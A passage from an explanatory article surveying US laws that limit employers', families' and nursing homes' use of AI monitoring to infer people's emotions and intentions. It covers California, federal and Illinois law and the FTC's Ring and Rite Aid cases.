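
SB 947 leaves enforcement mainly to the state Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors. An earlier version of the bill would have let workers sue for damages. The penalty is $500 per violation, although a court can order other remedies. California has nearly 17 million wage and salary workers, and when legislators considered SB 7, the commissioner's office warned that it would need extra money to handle more than a few dozen complaints a year.

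Annette Bernhardt of the UC Berkeley Labor Center told Merchant that the new laws were "a breakthrough moment in tech policy" but that much more remained to be done. Both points seem right. Banning AI from inferring employees' emotions is a large step for an American state, but the ban doesn't cover inferences about what employees plan to do.

### What California's privacy rules add

California's older privacy law may help the flagged employee more than SB 947 does. The California Consumer Privacy Act has fully covered employees since 2023, and its definition of personal information includes inferences that a business uses to build a profile of someone's behaviour, attitudes or predispositions. In 2022 the state's attorney general concluded that people have a right to know the inferences a business holds about them, including those it generated internally. The employee could therefore ask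 whether her employer has predicted that she will leave, and the employer may not retaliate against her for asking.

She has less power to have the inference deleted. The right to deletion covers information that a business collected *from* a person, which may not include a conclusion the business reached itself. She could ask for a correction, but she can't disprove a prediction about her future. The Act also leaves out government employers, most nonprofits and many small businesses.

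Regulations from the California Privacy Protection Agency, in force since January 2026, go further in two ways. One set of rules applies when technology replaces or substantially replaces human judgement in significant decisions, including hiring, promotion, pay, allocation of work and dismissal. From January 2027, a business must tell people before using such technology, explain its logic on request, and in some cases let them opt out. These rules cover the promotion that SB 947 doesn't. However, they don't apply if a person who understands the output considers it along with other relevant information and has the authority to decide differently. They therefore don't cover a manager who gives the flag real weight but makes her own decision.

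The other set of rules requires a risk assessment when a business uses automated processing to infer things such as an employee's reliability, predispositions or behaviour from systematic observation, which includes video recording. This is probably the American rule that best fits continuous monitoring that infers intentions. The employer has to weigh the benefits against the risks to privacy, and may have to show the full assessment only if the agency or the attorney general asks for it.

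An earlier draft would have given employees notice and opt-out rights whenever an employer profiled them through systematic observation, even if the employer made no significant decision. The agency dropped this provision in 2025 after businesses objected to the cost and breadth of the rules. Like the legislature, the agency considered regulating the inference itself but settled on mainly regulating how employers use it.

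### Federal labour law and other bills

Federal law protects workers in one situation where an employer punishes them for what it expects them to do. The National Labor Relations Act gives most private-sector employees the right to organise and to discuss their pay and conditions. In 2011, the National Labor Relations Board ruled that the research company Parexel broke the law by dismissing a woman to stop her from discussing pay with colleagues, even though she had not yet done so. By the same reasoning, an employer that dismisses a worker because of a software prediction that she will organise a union can't defend itself by saying that she had not yet organised anything.

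The protection has large gaps. The employee has to show why her employer dismissed her, which is hard if the prediction stays secret. Resigning alone isn't joint action, so the Act wouldn't normally protect someone flagged as likely to quit. The Act also excludes independent contractors and domestic workers employed by a family, such as many nannies. In a 2022 memo, the Board's general counsel proposed that intrusive electronic monitoring be presumed illegal in some circumstances, but a successor withdrew the memo in 2025.

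The Stop Spying Bosses Act, introduced in the United States Senate in 2023, would have restricted employers' use of software to predict behaviour unrelated to a worker's job. New York's BOSS Act took a similar approach. Neither became law in the session in which it was introduced. Restricting only predictions unrelated to the job would still allow the forklift and restaurant rota predictions, but employers would argue that resigning is related to the job too. A ban on predicting resignations, complaints and union activity would be clearer.

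### Illinois and the measurement of faces

Illinois regulates an earlier step, measuring the body. Its Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires a private company to give written notice and get a written release before it collects a fingerprint, voiceprint or scan of someone's face geometry. People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one, and the state's supreme court ruled in 2019 that they don't have to show further harm. The law therefore exposes companies to far greater liability than a $500 penalty that only officials can pursue. In 2024, legislators limited each person to one recovery for repeated scans by the same method.

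Drivers have sued under the Act over cameras in vehicles. In 2022, a federal judge in Illinois let a truck driver's lawsuit against Samsara proceed. The driver alleged that the company's dashboard camera had scanned his face geometry without the consent the law requires. Drivers have brought similar claims against Lytx, whose cameras monitor them for signs of distraction. These drivers didn't need to prove that a camera's inferences about them were wrong or had been used unfairly.

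But the Act protects people from intention inference only incidentally. It covers face geometry but not posture or gait, so software that used slumped shoulders to predict that a worker would resign might be legal. Courts also disagree about whether a scan must be able to identify someone for the Act to apply. In a 2024 case about photographs on Facebook, a federal appeals court in California held that it must. Under that ruling, a camera that measures only whether a driver's eyes are open may fall outside the Act. The EU's AI Act has no such requirement, so its definition of biometric data suits intention inference better.

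Consent is another weakness. The Illinois law specifically allows employers to make the release a condition of employment. An employee who must sign or lose her job has therefore given valid consent in Illinois, although European regulators would say she had no free choice.

Other Illinois laws fill some of the gaps. Since 2020, employers who use AI to analyse applicants' video interviews have had to explain how it works and get consent first. Since January 2026, employers have also had to tell people when they use AI in decisions such as promotion and dismissal, and may not use it in ways that discriminate. An employee passed over for promotion because AI predicted they would resign should therefore be told that AI was used, but not necessarily what it predicted.

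### Cameras at home

In the main federal case about home cameras, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, accused Ring in May 2023 of letting employees and contractors watch customers' private videos. According to the complaint, one employee viewed thousands of recordings belonging to at least 81 women over several months in 2017, choosing cameras in places such as bedrooms and bathrooms. The FTC also alleged that Ring used customers' videos to train algorithms without proper consent, and that weak security helped hackers take over accounts and, in some cases, threaten and insult people through their own cameras.

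Ring disputed the allegations but settled. It agreed to pay $5.8 million for refunds, limit access to videos, and delete certain videos along with the models and algorithms it had derived from them.

The FTC relied on a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. The ban is flexible enough to cover new technology, and the agency used it again in December 2023 against Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain whose facial recognition system had wrongly flagged shoppers as likely shoplifters. Rite Aid agreed not to use such systems for five years. But the FTC usually acts after the harm has happened, and the people affected can't sue under that law themselves.

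The Ring case also doesn't help someone who fears the account holder. Federal consumer law doesn't stop a man from searching his own camera's footage for signs that his partner is planning to leave. She may have a claim under state stalking laws, or if the camera records her undressed. She may also have a claim if it records sound, since California and some other states require everyone's consent to record a confidential conversation. That rule doesn't cover video without sound, even though a model can infer a great deal from pictures alone.

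State biometric law affects which features companies sell. Google has not offered familiar-face recognition on its Nest cameras in Illinois, and Ring left out Illinois and Texas when it launched a similar feature in late 2025. This gives visitors in those states some protection even if they don't know a camera is there. Neither restriction prevents a camera from describing what an unidentified visitor seems to be doing.

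### Cameras in nursing-home rooms

More than a dozen states, beginning with Texas in 2001, have passed laws on cameras that residents or their families put in nursing-home rooms. Legislators passed them mainly to expose abuse and neglect. The laws generally give residents a right to have a camera even if the home objects, and set rules on consent.

Under the Illinois law, in force since 2016, a relative or other representative can consent to monitoring for a resident if a doctor finds that she can't understand what it involves. The representative must first ask her, in front of a member of staff, whether she wants it, and can't overrule her if she objects. A roommate also has to consent, and can set conditions, such as pointing the camera away from their bed. The resident can ask for the camera to be off while she is dressing or bathing, and can withdraw consent at any time.

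This gives her more say than she would have in her own house, where her daughter could install a camera without asking anyone. It also gives someone who lacks the capacity to consent a legal right to refuse.

The law also bars the home from watching recordings without written permission, and generally lets people share them only to address a resident's health, safety or welfare. These rules would stop a daughter from selling bedroom footage to an insurer. It is less clear whether they cover a log showing that her mother got up seven times, because a log isn't a video or audio recording. "Welfare" is also vague. The resident's consent form covers pictures and sound, but not what software may infer from them.

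Most of these laws also don't govern systems that a nursing home installs for itself, such as an AI fall detector. Homes that take money from the federal Medicare and Medicaid programmes must respect residents' personal privacy and keep their medical records confidential, but federal rules don't specify what a home may infer from camera footage. A state could close this gap by extending its consent form to cover the home's own cameras and letting residents choose which inferences to allow.
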